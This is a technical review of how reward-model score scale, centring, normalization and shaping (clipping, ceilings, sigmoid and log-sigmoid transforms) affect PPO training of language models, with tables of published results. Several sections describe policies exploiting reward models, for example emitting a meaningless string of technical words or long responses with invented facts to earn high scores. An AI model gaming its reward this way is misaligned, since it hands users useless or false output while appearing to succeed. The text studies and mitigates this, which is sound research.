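Preference data usually contain only one judgement per pair. The training loss on such a pair always falls as the gap between the two scores widens, so the learning rate, the number of passes and the size of the network all affect how wide the gaps get. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimated scores converge to the true ones up to a constant. But the bound on the error contains the factor $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability that people prefer one response to the other. The factor is 4 for evenly matched responses and about 101 when people prefer one of them 99% of the time. Lopsided pairs are therefore of little use for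 estimating the scale, and the paper recommends comparing responses that are fairly close in quality.

Careless labelling also affects the scale. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the labeller's attention as a multiplier on the difference in quality, so we can't tell from comparisons alone whether the difference is small or the labeller is inattentive. The paper also gives a test of whether any single score can reproduce people's preferences. If people prefer A to B and B to C, each 73% of the time, then A scores 1 point above B and B 1 point above C, so people should prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they actually do so 60% of the time, no set of scores fits all three percentages, and training produces a compromise between them.

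A developer can check the scale by plotting the reward model's accuracy against the gap between the two scores in each pair. When Huang and colleagues did this, accuracy rose with the gap, but the models were still poorly calibrated. If the reward model ranked 75% of pairs with a gap of 2 correctly, instead of the predicted 88%, the scores would be about 1.8 times too spread out.

### Why the zero point still matters

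In theory the zero point doesn't affect the result of training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) notes that two rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt have the same optimal policy, because the normalizer $Z(x)$ cancels the constant. The constant doesn't change the average policy update either, but it can make individual updates much noisier.

A policy trained without a critic or KL penalty might choose between two responses with equal probability, one scoring 1 and the other −1. Each sample changes the first response's logit, the number from which the policy computes that response's probability. Sampling the first response gives an update of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and sampling the second gives −1 × −0.5 = 0.5, so every sample produces the same correct update. If 5 is added to both scores, the updates become 3 and −2. They still average 0.5, but their standard deviation is 2.5,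 so it takes 25 samples to reduce the noise to the size of the average update.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, add that such noise slows convergence and sometimes leads to a worse final policy. Centring also makes the update directly lower the probability of a below-average response. Without it, the update raises the probability of a bad response that has a positive score, though by less than it would for a good response.

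PPO's critic eventually learns the offset and subtracts it. Until then, the offset adds noise and also changes the advantages of later tokens more than those of earlier ones. Suppose scores average 4.8 and the critic predicts zero everywhere, as it did at the start of training in OpenAI's 2019 code. With λ at 0.95, the offset adds 4.8 to the advantage of the last token but only 0.33 to that of the first token in a 53-token response. If all the responses have that length, subtracting the batch's average advantage still leaves an error of about +3.1 at the last token and −1.4 at the first.

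This favours short responses. If the policy stops now, the end token's advantage includes the full offset of 4.8, but if it writes ten more tokens first, the current token's advantage includes only 2.9 of it. A negative offset rewards the policy for delaying the end. If the scores average zero, a critic that starts at zero is at least right on average.

How long the problem lasts depends on the critic's settings. Huang and colleagues clip the critic's loss so that changing a prediction by more than 0.2 within one batch doesn't reduce the loss any further. At that rate, learning an offset of 4.8 takes at least about 24 batches, out of about 2,000 in the run. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) updates only the critic for the first 30 steps of PPO, which gives it time to learn much of the offset before the policy changes.

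Where the program makes the shift also matters. Huang and colleagues build it into the reward model as a bias in the final layer. A critic copied from that reward model has the same bias, so its predictions and the scores have the same zero point. If the program instead subtracts 4.8 from each score after the reward model has run, the copied critic does not include the shift, and its predictions start out 4.8 too high.

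The zero point also determines how harsh a fixed penalty is. With the uncentred scores in the table above, the −1 for a missing end token would be 3 standard deviations below the mean for the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model, but only 1.4 below it for the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

### Doubling the scores is the same as halving β

Multiplying every score by a positive number $c$ turns the objective into

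$$c\,\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}=c\left(\mathbb{E}[r]-\frac{\beta}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

The factor outside the brackets doesn't change which policy is best, so doubling the scores has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β.

Normalizing the advantages doesn't undo this, because it divides the score and the penalty by the same number. The table shows three responses with β = 0.1. For simplicity, each response gets a single advantage, the critic predicts zero, and the program normalizes over just these three.

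| Response | Score | Log-ratio | Reward | Normalized advantage | Reward with doubled scores | Normalized advantage with doubled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 20 | 0 | −1.19 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| B | 1.5 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.26 | 2.6 | 1.11 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.07 | 1.0 | −1.31 |

Response A scores highest but has drifted furthest. With the original scores it has the lowest reward and the update makes it less likely, but if the scores are doubled, the update makes it more likely. Keeping the original scores and setting β to 0.05 gives rewards of 1.0, 1.3 and 0.5. These are half the rewards in the doubled column, so the normalized advantages are the same.

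The equivalence is exact only if every other setting measured in points of score is scaled too. These settings include the −1 penalty for a missing end token and the 0.2 limit on the critic. If the scores double and these settings stay the same, the penalty becomes milder relative to the scores, and the critic takes longer to catch up.

Huang and colleagues used a β of 0.05 at every model size. Dividing β by the standard deviation of the score gives 0.037 for the 2.8-billion-parameter reward model and 0.026 for the 6.9-billion-parameter one, so the larger policy's penalty was about 30% weaker relative to the spread of the scores.

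Whether to correct for such a difference depends on its cause. A reward model that separates good responses from bad ones more reliably should have wider gaps, and it makes sense to let the policy drift further to raise its score. Rescaling to a common spread would discard that information. But if the gaps are wide only because the reward model is overconfident, a larger β or a smaller scale is the right correction. The calibration plot helps distinguish the two cases.

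### Where programs centre and rescale

The common procedures differ mainly in whether they act before or after the program subtracts the KL term.

| Procedure | What it changes | Before or after the KL term | Does β keep its meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean zero on human-written answers | Score | Before | Yes, in raw points |
| Mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's responses | Score | Before | Yes, in fixed standard deviations |
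| Running mean and standard deviation | Score | Before | No, it drifts during training |
| Mean and standard deviation of each prompt's responses | Score | Before | No, it differs between prompts |
| Whitening of rewards in each batch | Reward at every token | After | Yes, but the procedure can add a charge for length |
| Advantage normalization | Advantage at every token | After | Yes |

**Human-written answers.** Huang and colleagues shifted every score in the dataset by the same amount so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, but a single shift can't remove the differences between prompts. An alternative, which *Direct Preference Optimization* attributes to earlier work, is to subtract the score of the human-written answer to the same prompt. Two posts in Huang and colleagues' paper show how much this can matter. The 1-billion-parameter PPO model's summary of the first post scored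 2.87, which was 4.5 points above the human-written one, while its summary of the second scored 1.33, level with the human-written one. But a single answer is a noisy baseline, since the human-written summary of the first post may have been poor.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* normalizes the reward model's scores on the starting model's responses to keep their scale consistent. In some of its experiments, the researchers kept collecting comparisons during PPO and retrained the reward model 19 times, each time with a new random final layer. Without normalization, the same β could have had a different effect after each retraining. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) describes a version that estimates the mean and standard deviation once, before PPO, and keeps them fixed.

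**Running statistics.** According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source PPO code standardizes the score and then subtracts the KL penalty. *Probing Preference Representations* standardizes the scores using the mean and variance of the last 1,000, which cover about 16 steps at 64 responses per step.

Dividing the score by a running standard deviation σ changes the effective strength of the penalty. Maximizing $r/\sigma$ minus β times the log-ratio is equivalent to maximizing the raw score with a penalty coefficient of βσ. If β is 0.05 and the spread of scores falls from 2 to 1 as the policy settles on similar responses, the penalty per nat falls from 0.1 to 0.05 raw points. The penalty therefore weakens just as the remaining differences in score become small and unreliable. The running mean also rises as the policy improves,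 so a response of constant quality receives a steadily lower reward, and the critic has to keep relearning its predictions. Because the normalized score can look flat throughout training, developers should plot the raw score as well.

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a 9-billion-parameter model with PPO on chat, mathematics and code. They sampled several responses to each prompt and normalized the scores within each group, as GRPO does. This exactly removes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. They report that training was more stable with this normalization and clipping.

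Dividing by the group's standard deviation also removes information about the size of the gaps between scores. Scores of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 on one prompt and 1, 2, 3 and 4 on another both become about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, even though a raw gap of 1 indicates a clear preference and a gap of 0.1 almost none. Measured in raw points, the KL penalty is then ten times weaker on the first prompt, where the scores give the least reason to prefer one response over another. Subtracting each prompt's mean without dividing would avoid this.

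*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* describes advantage normalization as an important part of the TRL library's PPO. It keeps the size of the policy update steady, but the critic still has to predict rewards on their original scale. Many programs therefore normalize both the score and the advantages.

The procedures that use one standard deviation for the whole dataset have another weakness, because that figure includes differences between prompts, which the comparisons do not determine. If scores for the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1, and the prompts' averages have a standard deviation of 1.5, the overall standard deviation is 1.8. Dividing by it reduces the spread within each prompt to 0.55, so the KL penalty becomes almost twice as strong as the developer probably intended. A more meaningful unit for β is the spread among several responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts.

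### Whitening and shorter summaries

The program whitens the full list of token rewards after subtracting the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues treat whitening as optional and trained models with and without it. Models trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries, and GPT-3.5 preferred these to the human-written ones less often. At similar summary lengths, the two versions performed about equally well.

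This doesn't establish that whitening makes summaries worse. The win rate of the PPO models generally rose with length, and Huang and colleagues couldn't tell whether longer summaries were really better or GPT-3.5 just liked them more. They don't say why whitening shortened the summaries, but the code suggests an explanation. It subtracts the mean of all the token rewards, divides by their standard deviation, and then adds the original mean back:

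$$\tilde r_t=\frac{r_t-\mu}{\sigma}+\mu$$

Since most tokens have a reward near zero, the effect on those tokens is

$$0\ \longrightarrow\ \mu\left(1-\frac{1}{\sigma}\right)$$

If μ is positive and σ is below 1, every such token gets a small negative reward.

Suppose a batch consists of 40-token responses whose scores average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Without the KL terms, each response's rewards are 39 zeros and one score, so μ is 0.05 and σ is about 0.39. Whitening turns each zero into −0.078 and a score of 2.0 into 5.0. The table applies the same numbers to three responses with equal scores.

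| Length of response | Score | Total reward before whitening | Total reward after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 40 tokens | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 60 tokens | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

The penalty on the 40 extra tokens equals a drop of 1.2 points in the original score. Long responses are at a disadvantage only if the program leaves out the padding after short responses, since otherwise short responses would receive the same penalty. The average reward must also be above zero. If it is below zero, whitening adds a bonus for every token and favours long responses. The scores in Huang and colleagues' runs were centred on human-written summaries and rose during training, so one would expect a length penalty, but this explanation still needs a direct test. Dividing by σ without subtracting and restoring the mean would rescale the rewards without this length effect.

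Whitening also makes the critic harder to reuse. *Don't throw away your value model!* uses the critic after training to guide text generation. It warns that a critic trained on whitened rewards makes predictions on a different scale from the raw rewards, so the generation program can't simply add the two together.

### What normalization did in experiments

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* compared three ways of processing the score or the advantage, and again judged them mostly by training curves. Its runs of these methods had no KL penalty in the comparison with plain PPO.

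- **Scaling the score.** The program divided each score by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards. The training curves looked much the same as without scaling, and the policy still collapsed into a few high-scoring patterns.
- **Normalizing and clipping the score.** The program subtracted the running mean, divided by the running standard deviation and cut off anything beyond a threshold. This made training steadier. With looser thresholds, the policy changed more and reached higher scores later in training, but the researchers caution that higher scores did not mean better responses.
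- **Normalizing and clipping the advantage.** A strict threshold had a similar steadying effect, but was harder to tune.

Without a KL penalty, there is no β for the reward scale to interact with, so multiplying the reward by a constant mostly changes the size of the gradient. Widely used optimizers such as Adam largely cancel that change, which makes the first result less surprising.

The second result doesn't separate the effect of normalization from that of clipping. One of the thresholds was 0.3 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 76% of them lie outside that range and are clipped to exactly 0.3 or −0.3. The reward then indicates little more than whether a response was above or below average. Clipping is nonlinear, so no choice of β can reproduce it, and it may well account for most of the improvement. Even this setting showed the same upward trends in the warning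 signs, and the researchers expected a collapse if training continued.

"Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I: PPO" recommends processing the score rather than the advantage. It also warns against combining many modifications, because limits on the advantage and on the critic's updates conflicted when used together. Its final method, PPO-max, normalizes and clips the score using the score's past mean and variance, then subtracts the KL penalty. A β published for normalized scores doesn't carry over to raw scores. A β of 0.05 on scores with a standard deviation of 1 is almost twice as strong as the same β on the scores of Huang and colleagues' largest reward model.

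In robot control, by contrast, scaling matters a great deal. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) found that it more than doubled PPO's average reward on three simulated walking and hopping tasks, and that dividing by a well-chosen constant worked as well as dividing by a running standard deviation. The paper suggests that unscaled rewards dominate the advantages because they are so much larger than the critic's early predictions. Rewards in such tasks can add up to thousands over an episode. A language model's score is usually a single number between about −10 and 10, and the critic often starts as a copy of the reward model, so scaling has much less to correct.

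### How the spread of scores affects learning speed

If all the responses that a policy is likely to write get the same score, the policy has nothing to learn from, however accurate the reward model is on other text. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn this into a theorem about the *reward variance*, which is the variance of the scores among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

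$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

If the variance is eight times smaller, this minimum time doubles. The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient shrinks along with the variance. That alone wouldn't rule out a slow start followed by rapid progress, so Razin and colleagues also show that the higher derivatives shrink, which prevents the gradient from growing quickly. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps. It gives only a minimum time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

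Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so an accurate reward model can give scores with very low variance. To test whether this matters in practice, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO, using ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of training prompts for which the compared responses came from the policy itself. They built a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. All the scores were on the same overall scale.

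| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Reward model, 50% policy responses | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Reward model, no policy responses | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Squeezed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version of ArmoRM improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did, even as measured by ArmoRM. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on ArmoRM directly. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. Its correlation with an average of variance and overall accuracy was the highest, at 0.94.

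Razin and colleagues note that the negative correlation for accuracy shouldn't be taken as a general rule, because these correlations come from only six reward models, one of which they designed to be accurate and slow. They also found that policies trained with accurate reward models reached a given true reward with less drift from the starting policy. With longer training on a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. In a second experiment with public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise correspondingly.

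It might seem that developers could speed up learning by multiplying the scores, since a factor of $c$ raises the variance by $c^2$. But this also divides the effective β by $c$. The same trade-off appears in the optimal policy. Differentiating its expected score with respect to $1/\beta$ gives the variance of the scores under that policy, so when β is large compared with the spread,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\approx\frac{\operatorname{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(r)}{\beta}$$

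*Learning from Failures* (2026) found this pattern in a synthetic experiment without PPO. The gain over supervised training tracked the variance of the reward divided by a temperature that acts like β. Multiplying the scores lets the policy move further but doesn't help the reward model distinguish responses it couldn't before. That is why Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

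When scores are uniformly close together, PPO's advantage normalization partly compensates by enlarging the differences between them, but it also enlarges the critic's errors. It can't correct an imbalance within a batch. If responses to half the prompts differ by about 2 points and responses to the other half by 0.2, the first half still has about ten times as much influence on the update after normalization. Normalizing each prompt separately would even this out, but it would also give small and possibly meaningless gaps as much weight as large ones.

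Another remedy is to choose prompts on which the policy's responses receive different scores. *MMR1* (2025) proves that the expected improvement from a simple policy-gradient step has a lower bound proportional to the prompt's reward variance, and it favours high-variance prompts when training models to reason about images and text. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) extends the principle to tasks without checkable answers by adapting the prompts to the current policy. Neither result comes from PPO with a critic, but PPO also gets no useful signal from the score when all responses to a prompt score the same.

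A wide spread of scores also causes problems early in PPO training. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) points out that while the critic's predictions have little to do with the scores, the variance of the scores passes almost entirely into the advantages. The paper adds that earlier tokens are affected more, but its own formula doesn't support that, because with γ at 1 every token gets the same variance from the score.

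The variance that slows PPO down is partly different from the variance that Razin and colleagues recommend. The policy learns which responses to prefer from score differences between responses to the same prompt. Differences between prompts only add noise until the critic learns to predict them. A developer can measure both kinds of variance before training by sampling about ten responses to each of a few hundred prompts. If most of the variance is between prompts, subtracting each prompt's average score or training the critic first should help. If there is little variance within prompts, the reward model probably needs more comparisons between responses from the current policy, since reward models trained on such comparisons separated the policy's responses best in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

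## Bounding and reshaping the score

Shifting and scaling preserve the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. A developer can also transform the scores nonlinearly, so that the same increase in score earns more reward for a poor response than for one that already scores very well. This keeps the reward model's ranking, apart from any ties it creates, but it changes which policy is best in a way that no choice of β can reproduce.

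### Why very high scores are the least reliable

When people almost always prefer one response to another, their judgements give little information about the size of the gap in score, so a lead of 5 points is hard to distinguish from a lead of 7. Excellent responses, which PPO searches for, are also rare in the data because the starting model seldom writes them.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) calculates how much such errors matter. It places responses on a scale from 0 to 1 by true quality and assumes the reward model misorders some of them. The optimal policy weights responses by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, so errors near the top have by far the largest effect. Suppose one reward model ranks the worse half of the responses backwards and the better half correctly, while another does the opposite. Both rank 75% of random pairs correctly, and with β at 0.1 on this scale, both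 lead to a policy with a KL divergence of 1.3 nats from the starting model. By the paper's formula, the first policy beats a random response from the starting model about 90% of the time, and the second only about 60%. As β approaches zero, these figures approach 100% and 50%.

Errors in the highest reward scores don't always make a policy worse than its starting point. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that true quality doesn't fall if the reward model's errors are independent of quality and very large errors are rare enough. If very large errors are more common, a KL penalty doesn't solve the problem. The reward models it examined had few extreme errors, but other researchers have seen quality fall during training. The paper's explanation is that errors aren't independent of quality, because responses with inflated scores tend to have features that people dislike.

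*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* provides some direct evidence for this. It examines the pairs on which its reward models disagreed most with people. In Chinese, the reward model gave higher scores to notably longer responses, many of which invented facts. In English, it gave low scores to responses that admitted a lack of information.

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked a policy trained on unshaped scores for slides about chip design in aerospace, and it replied with a meaningless string of technical and celestial words. They also compared the reward model's predicted chance that a response beats the starting model's answer with a separate language model's judgments. The two agreed fairly well up to a predicted chance of about 80%, which corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points in reward score. Above that, the prediction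 became unreliable.

### Why large scores are hard for the critic

The critic minimizes squared error, so a few extreme scores can dominate its training. If its predictions are off by 1 point for 63 responses and by 8 points for another, that one response accounts for about half of the total loss. The critic's errors then pass into the advantages. In the plain PPO runs of *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, the score distribution gradually developed a long tail, which makes such cases more common.

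Fu and colleagues found that the critic's loss was steadier when they bounded the reward. They support this with a theorem. If every token's reward lies between −1 and 1 and the discount factor γ is below 1, the variance of the discounted total reward $G_t$ satisfies

$$\operatorname{Var}[G_t]\le\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

At γ = 1, the usual setting in preference training, the right-hand side is infinite, so the theorem gives no bound. Even at the paper's setting of 0.999, it allows a variance of a million. The bound is so loose because the theorem allows for a large reward at every token, whereas the score arrives only once. A single score between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, whatever γ is. The KL terms add some variance, but this simpler argument is enough to show that bounding the score limits the noise in the critic's targets.

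### Ceilings, clipping and min–max rescaling

The table lists the main transformations of the score $r$.

| Transformation | Reward | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | $\min(r,c)$ | None | $c$ |
| Clipping | $\operatorname{clip}(r,\ \mu-s,\ \mu+s)$ | $\mu-s$ | $\mu+s$ |
| Min–max rescaling | $(r-r_{\min})/(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$ | 0 | 1 |
| Contrast with baseline answers | $r-\bar r_{\text{base}}$ | None | None |
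| Log-sigmoid | $\log\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ | None | 0 |
| Sigmoid | $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ | 0 | 1 |

Here $c$ is a constant, $\mu$ and $s$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores, and $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the running minimum and maximum. For the same prompt, $\bar r_{\text{base}}$ is the average score of several baseline answers and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference answer.

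A ceiling on the reward removes the incentive to score above it. All responses above the ceiling get the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps their relative proportions the same as in the reference model. When Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with different ceilings, lower ceilings greatly reduced exploitation of the reward model. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect, lowering the score but improving the responses.

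The right ceiling for the score depends on the reward model's zero point, which is arbitrary. A ceiling of 5 would be close to the average score from Huang and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter reward model, but almost three standard deviations above the average from their 2.8-billion-parameter one.

Clipping at $\mu\pm s$ is less strict than it looks, because the upper limit rises with the running mean as the policy finds higher-scoring responses. The clip removes outliers from each batch but doesn't stop the policy from gradually moving into unreliable scores. Normalizing before clipping, as *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* does, keeps the reward within fixed numerical bounds but still rewards a response for scoring above the recent average. Because the best threshold is hard to find in a few trials, the researchers suggest combining a loose one with other restraints on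 the policy.

Min–max rescaling bounds the reward. As long as the minimum and maximum scores stay the same, the rescaling is linear, so it mainly strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward. If scores have ranged from −10 to 15, one point of score is worth 0.04 after rescaling. A β of 0.005 then restrains the policy as much as a β of 0.125 would with raw scores.

The limit can also vary by prompt. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) steers a model during generation instead of training it. For each prompt, it samples several responses from the starting model and sets the bound on the reward to 1 or 1.5 times the range of their scores, up to an overall maximum. This avoids exaggerating differences on prompts where the scores barely vary.

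### Subtracting the score of baseline answers

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) have the starting model answer each training prompt up to five times before PPO begins (*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*). During PPO, they subtract the average score of those answers from the score of the new response. This removes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, but the reward stays linear and unbounded, so the optimal policy does not change.

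They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on dialogue, safety and summarization data. On harmlessness prompts, GPT-4 and human annotators together preferred the contrastive version to plain PPO 32% of the time and plain PPO 15% of the time, with ties on the rest. A separate reward model gave the contrastive version's summaries the higher score 74% of the time, but its responses to the safety prompts only 52% of the time. Using three or five baseline answers generally worked better than using one, but with about 100 prompts per test, the differences between three and five are mostly too small to distinguish from noise.

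The subtraction may not be the only cause of the gain, because Shen and colleagues also multiply the result by

$$\frac{\text{running mean of the raw score}}{\text{running mean of the contrastive reward}}$$

The policy begins as a copy of the model that generated the baseline answers, so the denominator, the average contrastive reward, starts near zero. If raw scores average 4 and contrastive rewards average 0.1, the factor is 40, which makes the KL penalty 40 times weaker relative to the score. If the denominator is slightly negative, the formula reverses the sign of the reward. A fixed factor would work better.

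The subtraction reduces noise while the critic is inaccurate, which seems to explain why the contrast helps better than Shen and colleagues' argument that it penalizes uncertainty. In their simplified analysis with scores of 0 and 1, the expected contrastive reward is multiplied by $1-c_0-c_1$, where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the reward model's error rates on bad and good responses. But the average raw score is $1-c_1$ for good responses and $c_0$ for bad ones, so the gap between them already shrinks by the same factor without the subtraction.

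### The log-sigmoid

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a transformation from a definition of success. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a reference answer. The policy they want is the reference model reweighted by the probability that each response is good:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;P(\text{good}\mid x,y)^{1/\beta}$$

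The optimal policy for any reward $u$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(u/\beta)$. The two match if $u=\log P(\text{good})$, and under the Bradley–Terry model that is

$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Suppose one response has a 99% chance of beating the reference answer and another has a 99.9% chance. With raw scores and β = 1, the optimal policy raises the odds of the second over the first by a factor of 10, although few people would notice the difference. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is 1.01. At β = 0.05, the factors become about $10^{20}$ with raw scores and 1.2 with the log-sigmoid.

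Well below the reference score, the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line, so improving a poor response still raises the reward by nearly the full amount. Above the reference score, the curve flattens. Learning stops early if the reference score is too low, and the transformation has almost no effect if it is too high. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues chose the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. To estimate this percentile, they sampled 64 responses per prompt and trained two small predictors, one for the mean score and one for the standard deviation. For harmlessness, the reference answers were variations on "I can't answer that".

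They used PPO to train a small PaLM 2 model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with reward models of only 220 million parameters. They trained with both the raw and the transformed reward at several values of β, to compare policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The transformed reward gave higher win rates at every KL divergence, as measured with both a larger reward model and a larger PaLM 2 model. It also produced fewer very high and very low scores. It made the policy much less likely to format answers as lists or tell users to consult a therapist or another professional, two behaviors that the raw reward encouraged.

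Both parts of the transformation were necessary. Centring the scores without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected from a linear shift. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference score of 0 for every prompt gave worse results than using raw scores. Each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant, which doesn't affect the optimal policy under a linear reward. The slope of the log-sigmoid varies with the score, however, so the constant affects where the incentive fades.

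### The sigmoid as a probability of winning

Fu and colleagues use the probability itself instead of its logarithm, and call the method Preference as Reward. They average over $M$ reference answers from the starting model:

$$r_{\text{PAR}}(x,y)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r_{\text{ref}}^{(m)}(x)\big)$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, each term is the probability that a person would prefer the new response to that reference answer. Maximizing the average therefore maximizes the win rate that the reward model predicts against the starting model. The table shows the reward and its slope (the gain in reward per extra point of score) at several score leads over a single reference answer.

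| Lead over the reference answer | Sigmoid | Slope of sigmoid | Log-sigmoid | Slope of log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.045 | −3.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | −0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

Raising the lead from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the sigmoid reward, while raising it from 3 to 6 adds only 0.045. If the reference model assigns equal probability to a response that leads by 6 and one that leads by 3, the optimal policy at β = 0.05 favours the first by about 2.5 to 1. With raw scores, the odds would be about $10^{26}$ to 1.

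The sigmoid and log-sigmoid flatten in nearly the same way at high scores but differ below the reference score. The sigmoid flattens there too, so a response that trails the reference by 3 points gains little reward from a small improvement. The log-sigmoid gives much more reward for the same improvement, but it has no lower limit, so a very bad response can still give the critic an extreme target. The sigmoid suits a policy that starts level with its reference answers, where the slope is steepest.

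Fu and colleagues tested several similar curves. Measuring scores relative to the reference answers worked better than applying the same curve to raw scores. They also tried a steeper sigmoid shifted to the right, so the reward rose slowly at first and then sharply around a lead of 3 points over the reference answers. The policy trained on this reward improved slowly and later exploited the reward model, even though the reward was always between 0 and 1. So besides being bounded, the reward curve has to be steep where scores are reliable and flat where they aren't.

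### The comparison on Gemma2-2B

The largest comparison of these methods comes from Fu and colleagues, who trained Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma2-2B on about 33,000 examples from the UltraFeedback preference dataset. The reward model ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. All the PPO runs started from the same supervised model and used a β of 0.005.

The sigmoid was compared with unshaped PPO and seven other methods. Four transform the score by standardizing it with a running mean and standard deviation, clipping it, applying min–max rescaling, or taking its log-sigmoid. The other three change the reward model. WARM averages the weights of several reward models (five here), ODIN trains separate outputs for length and quality and keeps only the quality output, and a third method adds a regularization term to the reward model's training.

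The table gives results after one pass through the training prompts. The language model DeepSeek-V3 judged each policy's responses against the supervised model's on the AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for a judge's tendency to favour longer answers. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Length relative to supervised model | MT-Bench |
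|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 50.0% | 1.0 | 4.56 |
| Unshaped score | 0.1% | 2.2 | 1.93 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3.5 | 1.51 |
| Clipping | 0.0% | 3.4 | 1.26 |
| Regularized reward model | 0.0% | 2.1 | 1.45 |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 4.1 | 1.36 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1.7 | 4.82 |
| Averaged reward models (WARM) | 60.7% | 1.2 | 4.73 |
| Min–max rescaling | 67.0% | 1.3 | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 1.3 | 5.06 |

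Five of the nine PPO runs ended with useless policies. Among the rest, the sigmoid's lead over min–max rescaling was small after one pass. It grew during a second pass, as the win rates of min–max rescaling and WARM fell while the sigmoid's stayed high. One reference answer per prompt worked as well as ten, so generating reference answers can take little extra computation.

### Other models and algorithms

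Fu and colleagues then compared only the sigmoid and the unshaped score, using Anthropic's helpfulness data and GPT-5-nano as the judge. With PPO, the results depended on the model:

- **Gemma2-2B:** The unshaped run's win rate began to decline after about 10,000 steps, while the sigmoid run kept improving.
- **Gemma2-9B:** The unshaped run's win rate fell to zero after about 2,600 steps. The sigmoid run stayed stable.
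- **Llama3.1-8B:** The unshaped run also collapsed, and the sigmoid run kept a win rate above 60%.
- **Qwen3-4B-Base:** Neither run collapsed, and both improved gradually.

The pattern was similar with A2C, an older algorithm that also has a critic but doesn't clip the policy update. On Gemma2-2B, the win rate fell to 40% without shaping but stayed near 74% with the sigmoid. On Llama3.1-8B, both versions were stable.

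The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. It slowed the decline in Llama3.1-8B's win rate, which ended at about 62% instead of 52%, but on Qwen3-4B-Base the unshaped score did slightly better, with 84% against 81%. This fits the view that much of the benefit comes from a steadier critic. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the critic's role, because GRPO also divides by the spread of each group's rewards, which restores some of the differences that the sigmoid shrank.

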